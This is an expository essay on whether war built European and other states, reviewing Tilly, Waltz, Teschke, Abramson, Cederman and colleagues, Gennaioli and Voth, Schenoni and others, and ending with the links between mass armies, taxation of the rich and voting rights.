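Tilly also warned against expecting newer states to repeat Europe's history. European rulers had to fight their own subjects for the means of war, and ended up dependent on courts, assemblies and lenders. Tilly observed that many states that became independent in the twentieth century got their weapons and military training from abroad, often with a guarantee of their borders. Their officers therefore had little need to bargain with taxpayers. The army could then overshadow every other organization, which made seizing power very tempting. So in Tilly's theory, war produces civil administration and limits on rulers only where rulers depend on their own population for the means to fight.

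### Why did rulers fight at all?

Benno Teschke, a scholar of international relations, opens *Does War Make States?* with a chapter called *After the Tilly Thesis* (2017). According to a review of the book, he argues that Tilly's account of war and the state is circular because it doesn't explain warfare. War led rulers to build states, and those states allowed them to wage more war, but this doesn't explain why they were fighting. If the fighting had a deeper cause, that cause might also explain the state.

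Part of the charge of circularity is easy to answer. Two things can strengthen each other over time without the reasoning being circular, as when a tax introduced for one war pays for a larger army in the next. The process also has a beginning, because armed lords fought one another long before national states existed. And Tilly did offer a motive. A lord who enlarged the area in which he alone could use force collected more tribute, and kings went on doing the same on a larger scale. In Lane's example, if the prince conquers a district that yields 20 million pounds in taxes and costs 12 million to hold, his tribute rises from 25 million to 33 million. His neighbours now have reason to arm, whether or not they want more territory themselves. In his 1990 book, Tilly wrote more bluntly that wars occur because "coercion works". He added that a ruler with a secure territory wants a buffer zone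 around it, and that once he has absorbed the buffer he wants another.

This reply explains why a ruler might fight, but it assumes that conquest is profitable. Teschke had argued in *The Myth of 1648* (2003) that it was profitable in early modern Europe because lords and dynasties lived on what they could take from peasants, so the surest way to become richer was to control more land and more peasants. If he is right, the military pressure that Tilly treats as normal in a system of states was stronger in that period than it need be in others, and rulers whose wealth comes from other sources have less reason to exert it.

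## Why did Kenneth Waltz expect states to imitate one another?

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz asked why states with very different governments and beliefs behave in much the same ways, such as arming when a neighbour arms. Earlier writers had mostly looked for the answer inside states, in their constitutions, economies or leaders, but Waltz looked for it in the structure of the international system. He traced the pressure on states to anarchy, so in his theory it matters little whether a ruler lives on what he takes from peasants or on taxes from factories. He was not trying to explain where the modern state came from.

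Waltz defined a system's structure by how its parts stand in relation to one another, what jobs they do, and how capabilities are spread among them. Within a country, courts, ministries and armies have separate jobs, and some give orders to others. States take orders from nobody, and they all do roughly the same jobs, such as taxing, legislating and defending their territory. The distribution of capabilities is therefore what distinguishes one international system from another, and Waltz measured it mainly by counting the great powers.

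Waltz assumed that states want at least to survive. Under anarchy they have to see to this themselves, a condition he called self-help. Governments are therefore wary of relying on foreigners for vital goods, and of any bargain that benefits a partner more than themselves, because the partner may later use the extra strength against them. They also balance, either internally, by building up their own forces, or externally, by finding allies. How quickly they must respond depends on the number of great powers. Waltz (1981) argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* that when there are several, states "live on narrow margins" and small changes in the military balance matter a great deal. Two superpowers with vast resources can react more slowly.

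### Firms and states

Waltz took his model from the economics of markets. Firm owners want to make a living and don't intend to create a market, but their separate decisions create one that limits them all. A baker who charges twice as much as the baker next door will lose customers, even though nobody has forbidden the higher price. Waltz argued that states form an international system in the same unplanned way, and then find it hard to leave because any of them may use force. Because there are only a few great powers, the system most resembles an oligopoly, a market with a handful of large sellers.

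In his fourth chapter, Waltz argued that such a system affects its members through competition and through socialization. Competition works by gains and losses. Some firms offer a better or cheaper product, and their rivals copy them or lose business until they go bankrupt. Among states too, if some do well, others "will emulate them or fall by the wayside". The survivors resemble one another either way, so Waltz expected a tendency toward "the sameness of the competitors". One of his examples is Admiral Tirpitz, who persuaded Germany around 1900 to build a battleship fleet on the ground that only a navy like Britain's could challenge Britain. (Imitation may also be unwise. The battleships spent most of the First World War in harbour, and Germany's submarines did Britain far more harm.)

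A group socializes its members by praising those who meet its expectations and ridiculing those who do not, until the deviants conform or leave. Waltz tested this on Soviet Russia, a state that seemed unlikely to conform. The Bolsheviks at first despised diplomacy, and Leon Trotsky, their first foreign minister, expected to issue some revolutionary proclamations and then close the ministry. But the Bolsheviks needed help from other countries. Lenin told a later foreign minister, Georgy Chicherin, to avoid big words at the Genoa conference of 1922. Chicherin dressed and behaved like a traditional diplomat, and he signed a treaty with Germany during the conference.

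Waltz uses "competition" to mean both selection and emulation. His comparison with markets best supports selection, since a bankrupt firm disappears whether or not other firms learn from it. But most of his historical examples show governments copying rivals they saw succeed.

### If rulers are foolish

Waltz expected states to imitate one another without assuming that they are broadly rational, an assumption Keohane traces back to Thucydides in *Realism, Neorealism and the Study of World Politics*. When Waltz called successful competitors rational, he meant only that they did better than others, possibly through "dumb luck".

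In Waltz's theory, rewards and punishments lead states to imitate one another. Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, traces this idea to the economists Armen Alchian, Stephen Enke and Milton Friedman. By the mid-twentieth century, there was considerable evidence that managers did not, and perhaps could not, make the calculations needed to maximize profit. The three economists replied that profitable practices would spread anyway, because firms that happened on them would grow while the rest shrank. Enke compared businessmen to equally clever houseflies on a cold night, when those inside a warm house live and those outside die. Waltz's book cites none of the three, but Rendall finds their influence unmistakable.

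John Mearsheimer, also a prominent realist, objects in *Reckless States and Realism* that Waltz loses more by this than he admits. If every great power were prudent, Mearsheimer argues, Waltz's world would be nearly peaceful, since conquest seldom pays and a state that grows too strong provokes a coalition against it. Waltz knew that history has been less peaceful than that and attributed this largely to domestic politics. He said his theory explained international outcomes, not the policies of particular states. But the policies of the great powers largely produce those outcomes, and balancing happens only if threatened governments see the danger and act on it. Nobody balanced effectively against Prussia between 1862 and 1870, when it won three wars, or against Germany in the 1930s. A coalition eventually defeated Hitler, but Mearsheimer thinks Germany would have kept control of much of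 Europe if he had not invaded the Soviet Union.

Reckless neighbours also make prudent states more dangerous. A prudent government cannot count on deterring a rival that ignores risks, or on allies that may misjudge the threat. It therefore has reason to seek a large margin of power, and sometimes to start a preventive war. Mearsheimer concludes that Waltz's theory works best as advice on how states should behave.

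Waltz's partial answer is that a pattern among states can survive many individual mistakes, just as a market can have a going price even if some shopkeepers are fools. But a market may have thousands of shopkeepers, while there have rarely been more than eight great powers, so one government's folly can decide the outcome. Without the assumption of rationality, the compulsion argument also requires selection to remove or shrink foolishly ruled states fairly often, because their rulers will often fail to copy what works. According to Rendall, most of Waltz's successors have preferred to assume that states pursue security rationally.

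### What Waltz did not claim

Waltz made a weaker claim than the compulsion argument requires. He expected states in similar positions to behave in similar ways, but he wrote that similar did not mean identical. His theory describes the constraints on governments. He thought that explaining a particular policy required a separate theory of foreign policy that takes account of domestic institutions. He compared using his own theory for this purpose to using the theory of gravitation to explain the wayward path of a falling leaf.

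Waltz also did not predict which of a rival's practices other states would copy, or how soon. A government impressed by a neighbour's victory might copy its rifles, railways, schools or constitution. Waltz admitted that his predictions were indeterminate, and that a defender of the theory could too easily blame any failure to copy on domestic conditions. Two decades later, in *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, he predicted that other powers would eventually balance the United States, but said that one could not tell from theory how long they would take.

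Waltz also exempted states outside the immediate arena of competition. He used this exemption to explain why Britain and the United States did not follow the continental powers in copying the Prussian staff system after 1870. The explanation is plausible, since the sea protected both, and Hintze would have agreed. But Waltz inferred from their failure to copy that they were outside the arena. If every state that fails to copy is counted as outside the arena, the prediction can never be wrong. A fair test has to measure the danger to a state, for instance by its borders and the size of its neighbours' armies, before looking at what it copied.

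In 2000 Waltz wrote that states "are free to disregard the imperatives of power" but must expect to suffer for doing so. A government may decide to accept the consequences. He thought Japan could not disregard those imperatives for long. He called it a "structural anomaly" for a country with an economy like Japan's to choose not to become a great power, and he expected Japan's reluctance to acquire nuclear weapons to fade along with memories of the Second World War. A quarter of a century later Japan still had none, and American protection had limited the consequences of its choice.

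### The nuclear exception

Waltz thought that secure nuclear forces free a state from much of the need to match its rivals. In his 1981 paper he distinguished defence, which makes an attack hard to carry out, from deterrence, which threatens the attacker with unbearable punishment. A country that cannot defend itself at all can still deter an attack if it has a second-strike force, meaning enough weapons to survive a surprise attack and hit back. In *Rethinking the "Nuclear Revolution"*, Walt lists Waltz with Bernard Brodie, Thomas Schelling, Robert Jervis and others who developed the idea that this kind of deterrence had transformed security.

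A rival's progress matters less under deterrence. The British battleship *Dreadnought* of 1906 had more powerful guns with a longer range, which made older battleships obsolete because battleships had to fight one another. Missiles do not have to fight missiles, so one side's better missiles do not make the other side's useless. Suppose a country has 100 missiles and no enemy would accept being hit by ten. If a surprise attack could destroy only 80 of them, the country is safe whether its enemy owns 500 missiles or 5,000. It has to worry if the enemy learns to destroy more than 90, or to shoot them down in flight. Waltz therefore made an exception for a breakthrough in missile defence.

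*Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a critical review in The National Interest, quotes Waltz as writing that "force comparisons are irrelevant" if no state can be confident of disarming another, and that a minimal deterrent works as well as a maximal one. In 2000, by his count, China had five to seven missiles that could reach almost any American target and a dozen or more that could reach the west coast. Waltz thought this might already amount to parity, since the United States would hardly risk Seattle and San Francisco on the chance that it had found every missile. A state that relies on deterrence also needs little territory to fall back on, which weakens the ruler's wish for ever wider buffer zones, a motive for war that Tilly had stressed.

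If Waltz is right, the compulsion argument fails at its third step, the claim that states lacking a rival's practice lose their conflicts and then their independence. A government with a secure deterrent can lag in tanks, taxation or administration for a long time without risking conquest. It must still keep its missiles hard to find and be able to order their use after an attack, so rivalry may put strong pressure on the few practices that protect the force. States without nuclear weapons also have a strong reason to copy nuclear states in this one respect. In *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, published in The National Interest, Waltz argued that nobody could build a conventional defence against the United States, and that only nuclear weapons could dissuade it from imposing its will.

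Waltz even thought that nuclear weapons might slow arms races, in a line quoted by the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009). Yet the superpowers acted as though force comparisons still mattered. By the mid-1980s they had more than 60,000 warheads between them, and each watched the other's totals closely. Waltz could call this foolish, and his theory allows for states to act foolishly. But if rivals may keep matching each other long after their survival has stopped depending on it, then imitation between two states does not prove that they had to imitate each other to survive.

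### How good is the comparison with evolution?

Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that they pass their traits on, and that some traits bring more success than others. States vary, but they have no genes, so it is less obvious what they inherit. Rendall suggests that lasting resources, institutions and "strategic culture", a country's settled beliefs about force and foreign affairs, carry traits from one generation of leaders to the next. Between states, traits spread mostly by imitation, which he compares to having students instead of babies. He considers the United States, once a British colony, the only indisputable case of a great power's former colony becoming a great power itself.

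Imitation fits awkwardly with the comparison to natural selection. A slow gazelle cannot copy a fast one, so a herd gets faster only as the slow ones die. States can copy one another, but selection acts only on traits that last, so it has less effect the more readily states change. Waltz's account of emulation assumes that states are flexible, but his claim that some fall by the wayside assumes that they resist change. Some states may well be flexible and others resistant, but his theory gives no way to tell which are which.

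Selection among states may also be weak. In 1952 the economist Edith Penrose objected to the evolutionary theory of firms that nothing ensures a constant surplus of firms, so competition need not be so fierce that only the best survive. The objection applies even more to states, few of which die nowadays. States as different as Norway, Niger and North Korea survive. Where states did fall, geography often mattered more than policy. Germany conquered Belgium and Norway in 1940 but left Switzerland and Sweden alone, and superior Swiss and Swedish diplomacy is unlikely to explain the difference.

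Waltz replied that large firms seldom go bankrupt either, yet their fortunes rise and fall, as do those of great powers. Rendall thinks this is a good reply but says it changes what selection favors. Sweden dropped out of great-power politics and had three centuries of relative calm. Prussia kept expanding and became the core of a Germany that twice tried to dominate Europe and ended up partitioned. Sweden was a much safer model, but Prussia did far more to shape international politics. Rendall therefore defines a state's fitness as its expected influence over international relations. He concludes that great powers behave as if they were maximizing influence rather than security, whether or not anyone in them intends it, because more cautious states either don't become great powers or don't remain so.

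Rendall's argument accounts for much of the recklessness that troubled Mearsheimer, but it is hard to test. Luck can make a state's actual influence differ from its expected influence, and there are too few great powers for the luck to average out. The argument also narrows the claim that rivalry compels states, because if Rendall is right, the pressure is greatest on those that want to remain great powers. A government content with Sweden's position can resist much of that pressure, as long as its neighbours leave it alone.

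Selection also happens inside states, and it may favour practices that do not strengthen the state abroad. Mass nationalism made revolutionary France formidable, but monarchs elsewhere were wary of using it because it threatened their thrones. Only by the late nineteenth century had governments learned to use it to strengthen themselves at home as well as abroad. Rendall argues that voters in democracies mostly reward leaders who keep them safe, so democratic great powers pass up some wars that would increase their influence.

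By the logic of the market, such states should lose out. The Marxist Rosa Luxemburg similarly predicted that firms run by their workers would have to exploit labour as other firms did or go broke. Rendall cites evidence against this. Worker-run firms are rare because people seldom start them, and they seem to be no less productive than other firms and no more likely to fail. Workers who share in the earnings have more reason to work hard and need less supervision, which can make up for not maximizing profit. Rendall thinks the Western democracies withstood the Soviet Union in a similar way, since it competed harder for influence but from a smaller economic base.

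## Does the historical record show that war built states?

Hintze and Tilly relied mostly on the histories of a few well-known countries, most of which had won their wars. More recent researchers have mapped every European state they could identify, matched the borders to lists of wars, and compared what different rulers collected in taxes. "War built states" can mean that war made states larger or that it made them better at taxing and administering. Each claim needs its own evidence. The Habsburg and Russian empires, for example, gained the most land in the three centuries before the French Revolution, but both were slow to introduce direct rule.

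### Did war make states larger?

In *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State*, Abramson (2016) mapped the states of Europe from 1100 to 1790. He counted a territory as a state if it could tax and no foreign power occupied it, and he treated territories with a common ruler as one state. By these rules, even tiny members of the Holy Roman Empire count as states.

Between 1400 and 1790 the mean size of a state rose from about 33,000 to 71,000 square kilometres. Tilly's theory predicts such growth, but a few very large states pulled the mean up. For nearly the whole period, at least three-quarters of states were smaller than the mean. The median state shrank from about 15,000 square kilometres in 1100 to about 290 in 1790, smaller than Malta. Some states shrank by dividing. The county of Nassau, in western Germany, was a single state until 1255, when two brothers divided it along the river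 Lahn. In 1303 the northern part split into three, and during the fourteenth century one of the three conquered the other two.

Small states also lasted longer. Among states that had already survived a century, one at the 75th percentile of size was about a third less likely to survive the next period than one at the 25th. Abramson found no sign that this pattern changed during the "military revolution", the spread of siege guns, costly fortresses and large drilled armies between roughly 1450 and 1700.

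His explanation is economic. As trade revived, merchants in a belt from the Low Countries through the Rhineland to northern Italy became rich enough to resist kings and emperors, while large territorial states formed where towns were few. Rich cities could hire soldiers, as Tilly had also noted. Venice's revenue in the fifteenth century was 60 per cent greater than France's. In 1385 the Swabian League, an alliance of German towns, raised more than 12,000 infantry, though it lost the battle of Döffingen three years later, partly because some forty commissioners from the towns had to agree on tactics.

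To test this, Abramson divided the map into squares of 10,000 square kilometres and found more states in squares with more townspeople. But small independent states might have encouraged towns, so he needed something that affected towns and that no ruler could influence. He used climate, measured by how far temperatures departed from the best level for growing cereals such as wheat, which fed the towns. He estimated that doubling a square's urban population added about 0.4 to 0.9 of a state. The method works only if climate affected the number of states through towns alone. Good harvests could also have enriched rural lords, though the result held when Abramson controlled for estimated income per head.

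Outside the belt of towns, his maps fit the bellicist theory better. There the number of states began to fall in the early fifteenth century, and their average size began to rise in the early sixteenth.

*War Did Make States* (2023), by Lars-Erik Cederman and colleagues, is a reply to Abramson that uses his own maps. They object that a measure of the typical state gives a territory the size of a town the same weight as France. Their alternative is an index of concentration. It takes each state's share of Europe's area, squares it, and adds up the squares:

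C = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The result is the chance that two places picked at random belong to the same state. A continent ruled by a single empire would score 1, and one divided into many tiny states would score close to 0.

If a continent has ten states, each with a tenth of the land, its index is 10 × 0.1², or 0.10. Suppose that three centuries later two states have gone, one survivor has 44 per cent of the land, and the other seven have 8 per cent each. The index is now 0.44² + 7 × 0.08², or about 0.24. The mean share has risen from 10 to 12.5 per cent, but the median has fallen from 10 to 8. So the typical state has shrunk while the continent has become much more concentrated.

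Something similar happened in Europe, where the index rose from 0.09 in 1490, about the value for eleven equal states, to 0.23 in 1790, between the values for four and five. Over the same period the number of states fell only from 263 to 215. By this count, most of the fall to Tilly's 25 or so states came after the French Revolution. The index, calculated from a different atlas, stayed above 0.3 throughout the nineteenth century, but it fell after the First World War and stood at 0.17 after the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up. Cederman and colleagues accept that bellicist theory cannot explain this reversal without adding nationalism and international norms against conquest.

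A rising index doesn't show that war was the cause, so researchers matched the borders to a catalogue of 346 interstate wars. They compared maps five years apart and counted land as a war gain if the states that gained and lost it had just fought on opposite sides. This method probably understates the role of force, because it counts a province surrendered under threat as a peaceful gain. Prussia from the mid-seventeenth century and Russia from the mid-sixteenth grew mainly by war. Much of the Habsburgs' early growth came from marriage, and much of their later growth came from wars against the Ottomans. France gained somewhat more land peacefully than by war. Across all pairs of states, larger states gained land from smaller ones much faster when the two were at war.

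The study also explains why small states seemed safer in Abramson's results. Large states disappeared more often overall, but in wartime small states were far more likely to disappear. In peacetime states could end through inheritance, as when Bavaria's ruling line died out in 1777 and its lands merged with those of the Palatine branch of the family. Suppose, with invented figures, that 3% of large states and 1% of small ones disappear in five years of peace, while 1% of large states and 4% of small ones disappear in five years of war. If states spend nine-tenths of their time at peace, an average of 2.8% of large states and 1.3% of small ones disappear every five years, so large states disappear more often overall even though they are safer in war.

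Some of the other results weaken under a stricter comparison. States that had conquered a lot tended to conquer more, which suggests that one conquest helped bring about the next. But a state such as Prussia might have had some lasting advantage that explains both its early and late conquests. To allow for this, Cederman and colleagues add "fixed effects", which in practice compare each state only with itself at other times. The link between a state's past conquests and its later gains is then too small to distinguish from zero, and the link between past and later losses, already weak, disappears. When they instead compare each pair of states with itself at other times, most of the effect of past conquests remains. The evidence that conquest led to more conquest is therefore mixed, and weaker than the evidence that war moved land toward larger states.

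Much of the disagreement between the two studies is about what to count. Abramson counts every state equally and asks what happened to most of them, while Cederman and colleagues give weight to land and ask who ended up ruling it. They conflict more directly over whether war favoured large states. Abramson inferred from states' sizes and survival alone that it did not. Cederman and colleagues included wars in their analysis, so their evidence on this point is better. Their main results also held when they controlled for towns, but this does not refute Abramson's account of where small states lasted, because towns could have protected many small states while war enlarged a few big ones.

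### Did war make states better at taxing?

Medieval Europe had many wars but few strong administrations. Gennaioli and Voth (2015), in *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, explain this with a model in which two rulers decide how much of their country to bring under central taxation. Centralizing is expensive because a ruler has to fight or buy off local lords. He starts with the districts that resist least, so each further one costs more. If war then breaks out, it uses up both rulers' current revenue, and afterwards the winner collects the loser's revenue as well as his own.

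The threat of war gives a ruler one reason to centralize and two reasons not to. More revenue may improve his chance of winning. But the war will consume some of it, and the enemy may capture the rest. In a simple version of the model, each ruler's revenue comes to

R = (1 − 3θ/4) / (c − λθ)

Here θ is the chance of war, c is the cost of centralizing, which is higher in a divided country, and λ is how much extra money improves the chance of winning. With no threat of war, revenue is 1/c. A threat raises revenue only if λ is greater than three-quarters of c.

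Suppose that c is 1 in a cohesive country and 1.2 in a divided one, and that the chance of war is 40 per cent. If the cohesive country's revenue in secure peace is set at 100, the formula gives these figures:

| Situation | Cohesive country | Divided country |
|---|---|---|
| No threat of war | 100 | 83 |
| Threat of war, money matters little (λ = 0.5) | 88 | 70 |
| Threat of war, money matters more (λ = 0.8) | 103 | 80 |
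| Threat of war, money matters a lot (λ = 1) | 117 | 88 |

When money matters little to the outcome of war, the threat of war leaves both countries with weaker administrations than they would have had in peace. When money matters moderately, only the cohesive country strengthens its administration. If that country also fights more effectively than its rival, the gap can widen. The divided country's ruler may then collect less and less revenue as money becomes more important, because he would probably lose anyway. Gennaioli and Voth describe such rulers as rationally dropping out of the competition.

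Gennaioli and Voth compared the revenues of the opposing sides in 374 European battles between 1500 and 1800. Before 1650, the richer side won less than half the time, and a larger revenue advantage did not help. After 1650, the richer side won more often, and its chances improved as its advantage grew. Between 1500 and the 1780s, English tax revenue per head rose from about 1.5 to 15.5 days of an urban worker's wages, while the Ottoman Empire's fell from 1.7 to 1.5. Gennaioli and Voth identified divided countries by their land area, ethnic or linguistic diversity, and the number of states on their territory in 1300. After 1650, the tax burden fell from one half-century to the next in a third of cases for divided countries, but in only an eighth for cohesive ones.

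Gennaioli and Voth's model is more convincing than their test of it. Their statistical analysis covers only about 255 battles, 38 of them from before 1650, so the early estimate is too imprecise to show that money became more important. Their main analysis of taxes has 53 observations. Causation may also run the other way, since a king with a full treasury may start more wars. They try to avoid this problem by using wars among a country's neighbours to predict its own, and they still find that more war went with more revenue, but the neighbours' wars are a fairly weak predictor. They also name early China among the places where frequent war produced no centralized state, whereas Broadstreet's *Why War Didn’t Make the Chinese State* describes Qin, which unified China in 221 BCE, as the world's pioneer in state administration.

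Still, the model explains how the same war can lead one government to reform and another to decide that reform is not worth the trouble, a possibility that bellicist theory often leaves out.

### Causes other than war

Some of the offices that Tilly traced to early modern war predate it. Grzymala-Busse (2023), in *Tilly Goes to Church*, dates England's central courts and taxation to the twelfth century and argues that rulers borrowed much of their administration from the Catholic Church. The papacy already knew how to collect taxes, answer large numbers of petitions and keep accounts, and clerics who worked for kings brought these skills with them.

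The popes saw the Holy Roman emperors as dangerous rivals, so they allied with the emperors' enemies and paid others to fight them. While the emperors were away at war, German princes and cities took over local government. The empire had no central taxation, parliament or courts until about 1500. The kings of England and France, whom the popes often left alone or needed as allies, had a much easier time building central institutions.

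War is part of this explanation too, though here it broke up central authority. And medieval courts and chanceries, the offices that wrote a ruler's documents, cannot explain why English taxes rose so steeply in later centuries. Grzymala-Busse's argument about timing is stronger. Germany and Italy stayed fragmented until the nineteenth century, long after gunpowder should have made their small states unviable. Duck of Minerva's *Recentering the Catholic Church in European State Transformation* (2021) questions whether this is a problem for Tilly, since larger states did eventually absorb the small ones. But a delay of three centuries means selection was so slow that a German prince in 1600 could reasonably have expected his state to outlive him.

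Dynasties changed the map as well. Gorski and Sharma, in *Beyond the Tilly Thesis*, attribute the large fall in the number of sovereign states in western Europe to inheritance. While families divided their lands among sons, as in Nassau, states multiplied. Primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits everything, stopped the divisions, but marriages and the extinction of families continued to join territories. The number of states would therefore tend to fall even if nobody fought. Sharma, in *Kinship, Property, and Authority*, concludes that scholars have overstated the role of coercion. Cederman and colleagues reply that peace treaties often arranged the marriages, so a dynastic union could also reflect a military defeat. France's peaceful gains suggest that inheritance and purchase still mattered, but they do not explain who taxed the new territory.

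Trade is harder to separate from war because it helped to pay for war. Spruyt describes economic theories in which the revival of commerce came before the new armies and made large-scale mercenary warfare possible. If that is right, expensive wars and the tax state may both be partly results of commerce. The plague of the fourteenth century also made labour scarce, which strengthened peasants against their lords and weakened the feudal order that constrained kings. Economists in this tradition think that territorial states did well because they made trade cheaper and provided public goods, as well as winning battles. The theories differ on how towns affected royal power. In Abramson's account rich towns kept kings out, while in the theories that Spruyt describes merchants allied with kings against the lords. Both could have happened, the first in regions with many towns and the second in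 regions with few.

### Outside Europe

Latin America long seemed the clearest exception to bellicist theory. The sociologist Miguel Centeno argued that its states stayed weak because they fought limited wars and paid for them with foreign loans and customs duties instead of income taxes. Schenoni objects in *Overview* (2024), the opening chapter of the book *Bringing War Back In*, that this account fits the twentieth century better than the nineteenth. According to the summary of the book on Broadstreet, a blog about historical political economy, nineteenth-century Latin America had almost twice as many wars between states as Europe did, and they lasted twice as long on average. Centeno himself had noted that victory enlarged the governments of Argentina, Brazil and Chile.

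Few Latin American states ceased to exist in these wars, so the region shows what happens to losers that survive, which is hard to observe in Europe. In 1864 Paraguay went to war with Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay. Schenoni considers Paraguay the most capable of the four, but by 1870 it had lost what was arguably the deadliest international war between 1815 and 1914. Over the following decades Argentina built a strong state, while Paraguay's became weak.

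Schenoni explains such cases in two stages. Preparing for war enlarges the army and raises taxes on both sides. Victory then vindicates the politicians and officials responsible, who go on to build railways and schools, while defeat discredits them and their opponents dismantle what they built. Schenoni compared winners and losers of wars in the late nineteenth century. Their railway mileage and revenue per head had followed similar trends before the wars, but afterwards the losers fell behind for more than twenty years.

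The comparison is fair only if luck played a large part in deciding the wars. If weak states tended to lose, their later decline might have come from whatever had made them weak. Schenoni thinks that state capacity does not determine who wins, but this seems to conflict with Gennaioli and Voth's evidence on battles after 1650. It is somewhat reassuring that winners and losers followed similar trends before the wars. Prussia after 1806 and Germany and Japan after 1945 recovered from crushing defeats, which Schenoni attributes to new threats that again made a strong state necessary. He may be right, but the theory then predicts lasting decline only for losers that face no new threat.

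The political scientist Didac Queralt makes a different case against bellicist theory in *Pawned States* (2022). He agrees that wars in the poorer parts of the nineteenth-century world were larger and more frequent than historians usually assume. But governments there could borrow abroad. With a loan from London, a government could buy rifles without the tax offices and bargaining that Tilly had described. It would still need taxes to repay the loan unless it defaulted, as many Latin American governments did.

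Schenoni disputes this for Latin America. Using data up to 1913, he found that tariffs, customs revenue and foreign loans stayed the same or fell during military disputes, probably because of blockades and defaults. Currencies lost value instead, which means governments were paying for war by printing money, in effect taxing anyone who held it. Coups and civil wars were twice as likely. This is good evidence that Latin Americans paid for their wars themselves, but weaker evidence that war built administrations, because printing money takes far fewer officials than collecting an income tax. It also doesn't settle Queralt's broader argument, which compares several regions of the world.

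The political scientist Jeffrey Herbst blames Africa's weak states partly on geography. As Spruyt summarizes the argument, population was thin and administration expensive, so precolonial rulers concentrated on a core area and their control faded with distance. After independence, other countries recognized the colonial borders, and governments no longer had to control a territory to keep it. Herbst complains that these borders are "too strong". Bellicist theory would predict weak states in a region with little interstate war, so Herbst's account of Africa supports the theory more than it refutes it. But according to *War Did Make States*, Mark Dincecco and colleagues found that African warfare did produce states with high fiscal capacity, although these "special-interest states" also had a lot of internal conflict.

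Korea and Japan more directly challenge the claim that war built states. Chin-Hao Huang and David Kang argue that between about 400 and 800 CE both countries built states by emulating and learning from China, not because of military competition. Japan's Taihō code of 701, for example, followed Chinese models. But the Korean kingdom of Silla and its Chinese allies destroyed two rival kingdoms in the 660s, so the argument depends on whether reforms followed contact with China or military danger.

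### When war raises state capacity

War is not always necessary for building a state, and often it does not build one. The cases suggest several conditions that make war more likely to build a state, though none of these studies tests all of them together.

For war to build states, money and the organization it buys must affect who wins. Otherwise, a ruler who builds an efficient tax system may only be making his country more attractive to conquer.

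For war to build a state, the ruler also has to raise the money from his own population. Foreign loans or a generous ally let him fight without a tax administration, at least until the lender refuses or the ally leaves. Even money raised at home does little to build a state if it comes from inflation or plunder.

A ruler must also be able to overcome or buy off the people who would lose from central taxation. This is easier in a country with few entrenched local powers, a supply of trained clerks and a commercial economy to tax. In Europe, rulers owed some of these advantages to the Church and to merchants rather than to war.

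The new offices also have to outlast the fighting. They are more likely to survive after a victory, which gives the people who run them prestige and political allies, or when a rival is likely to return or a war debt must be serviced in peacetime. Eighteenth-century Britain had all three conditions, and its excise service kept growing. Paraguay was defeated in 1870, and its wartime state did not recover.

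## Did citizens gain rights because rulers needed them to fight and pay taxes?

A state can grow strong without becoming more responsive to the people it governs. Tilly thought rulers became more responsive where they had to bargain with their own subjects for soldiers and taxes. But war might also make rulers less responsive. Rousseau's *War and Rights* contrasts an "extraction school", which expects large wars to promote democratic institutions indirectly, with the "garrison state" hypothesis that states under severe threat become autocracies. Hintze's Prussia seems to fit the garrison state hypothesis.

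If Tilly is right, ordinary people should have gained the most rights when governments needed the most soldiers, and the fewest where governments had money from elsewhere.

### The rise and fall of the mass army

Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, collected figures on the armed forces of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. These are the averages for years in which the powers were at war:

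| Century | Size of armed forces | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Armies grew in every century, but until the twentieth they grew only about as fast as populations. In the world wars, the share of the population in the armed forces sometimes passed 10 per cent.

Onorato and colleagues attribute the change mainly to railways. Earlier armies had to haul their food by wagon or take it from the country they marched through, and Napoleon's armies moved quickly partly because they would have starved if they had stayed in one place. France was the first to make major military use of railways, in its 1859 Italian campaign. After that year, wartime forces were on average two million larger, and the share of the population under arms was about two percentage points higher. The French Revolution,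 with its idea of the "nation in arms", had no detectable effect across the great powers as a group.

Later technology reduced the need for soldiers, because missiles and guided bombs could destroy a target from far away. By the late 1970s, Soviet planners feared that American precision weapons would wreck their plan to push a mass army quickly across Europe. After 1970 the share of the population mobilized fell back to roughly what it had been before 1859. The evidence for this decline is weaker than that on railways, because the great powers fought few wars after 1970. Replacing cruise missiles with nuclear weapons in the analysis also gives much the same results, so they can't show which weapon mattered.

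Great powers therefore needed millions of ordinary men for only about a century.

### Taxes on the rich

In *The Conscription of Wealth*, Scheve and Stasavage (2010) argue that conscripting the poor in mass mobilizations led to demands for heavier taxes on the wealthy, so that they too would bear a share of the war. In *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012), they tested this on two centuries of inheritance taxes by comparing how these taxes changed in countries that mobilized or extended the vote with how they changed elsewhere over the same years. They found very strong evidence that mass mobilization raised these taxes and little evidence that extending the vote did.

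The weak effect of the vote is surprising, since one would expect poor voters to tax the rich. The New Rambler's *Taxation as Compensation*, a review of Scheve and Stasavage's later book, reports that in 1900 the average top income tax rate was lower in advanced economies with universal male suffrage than in those without it. Top rates also did not rise significantly in the ten years after a country adopted it.

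A simpler explanation is that governments taxed the rich because total war is extremely expensive and the rich have money. This is probably part of the reason, but governments can also borrow or tax everyday goods such as beer and soap, as eighteenth-century Britain did. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, add that the rich resist because they expect the war itself to reduce their wealth. Using data on up to 18 countries, they conclude that mass warfare raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it. So the outcome depended on the strength of elites as well as the government's need for soldiers.

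### The vote

Ferejohn and Rosenbluth's *Forged Through Fire* is the best-known recent statement of the argument about suffrage. As quoted in the Claremont Review of Books, they write that governments desperate for manpower "may be forced to pay more attention to the common man". Ticchi and Vindigni (2008), in *War and Endogenous Democracy*, argue that a state can force conscripts to the front, but a mass army is effective only if its men put effort into fighting, and for that they need something to gain.

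Britain's expansion of the vote in 1918 fits this explanation well. In 1914 about four in ten British men could not vote, and the residence rules would have disqualified many who were serving abroad. The Representation of the People Act of 1918 gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, to servicemen from the age of 19, and to women over 30 who met a property qualification.

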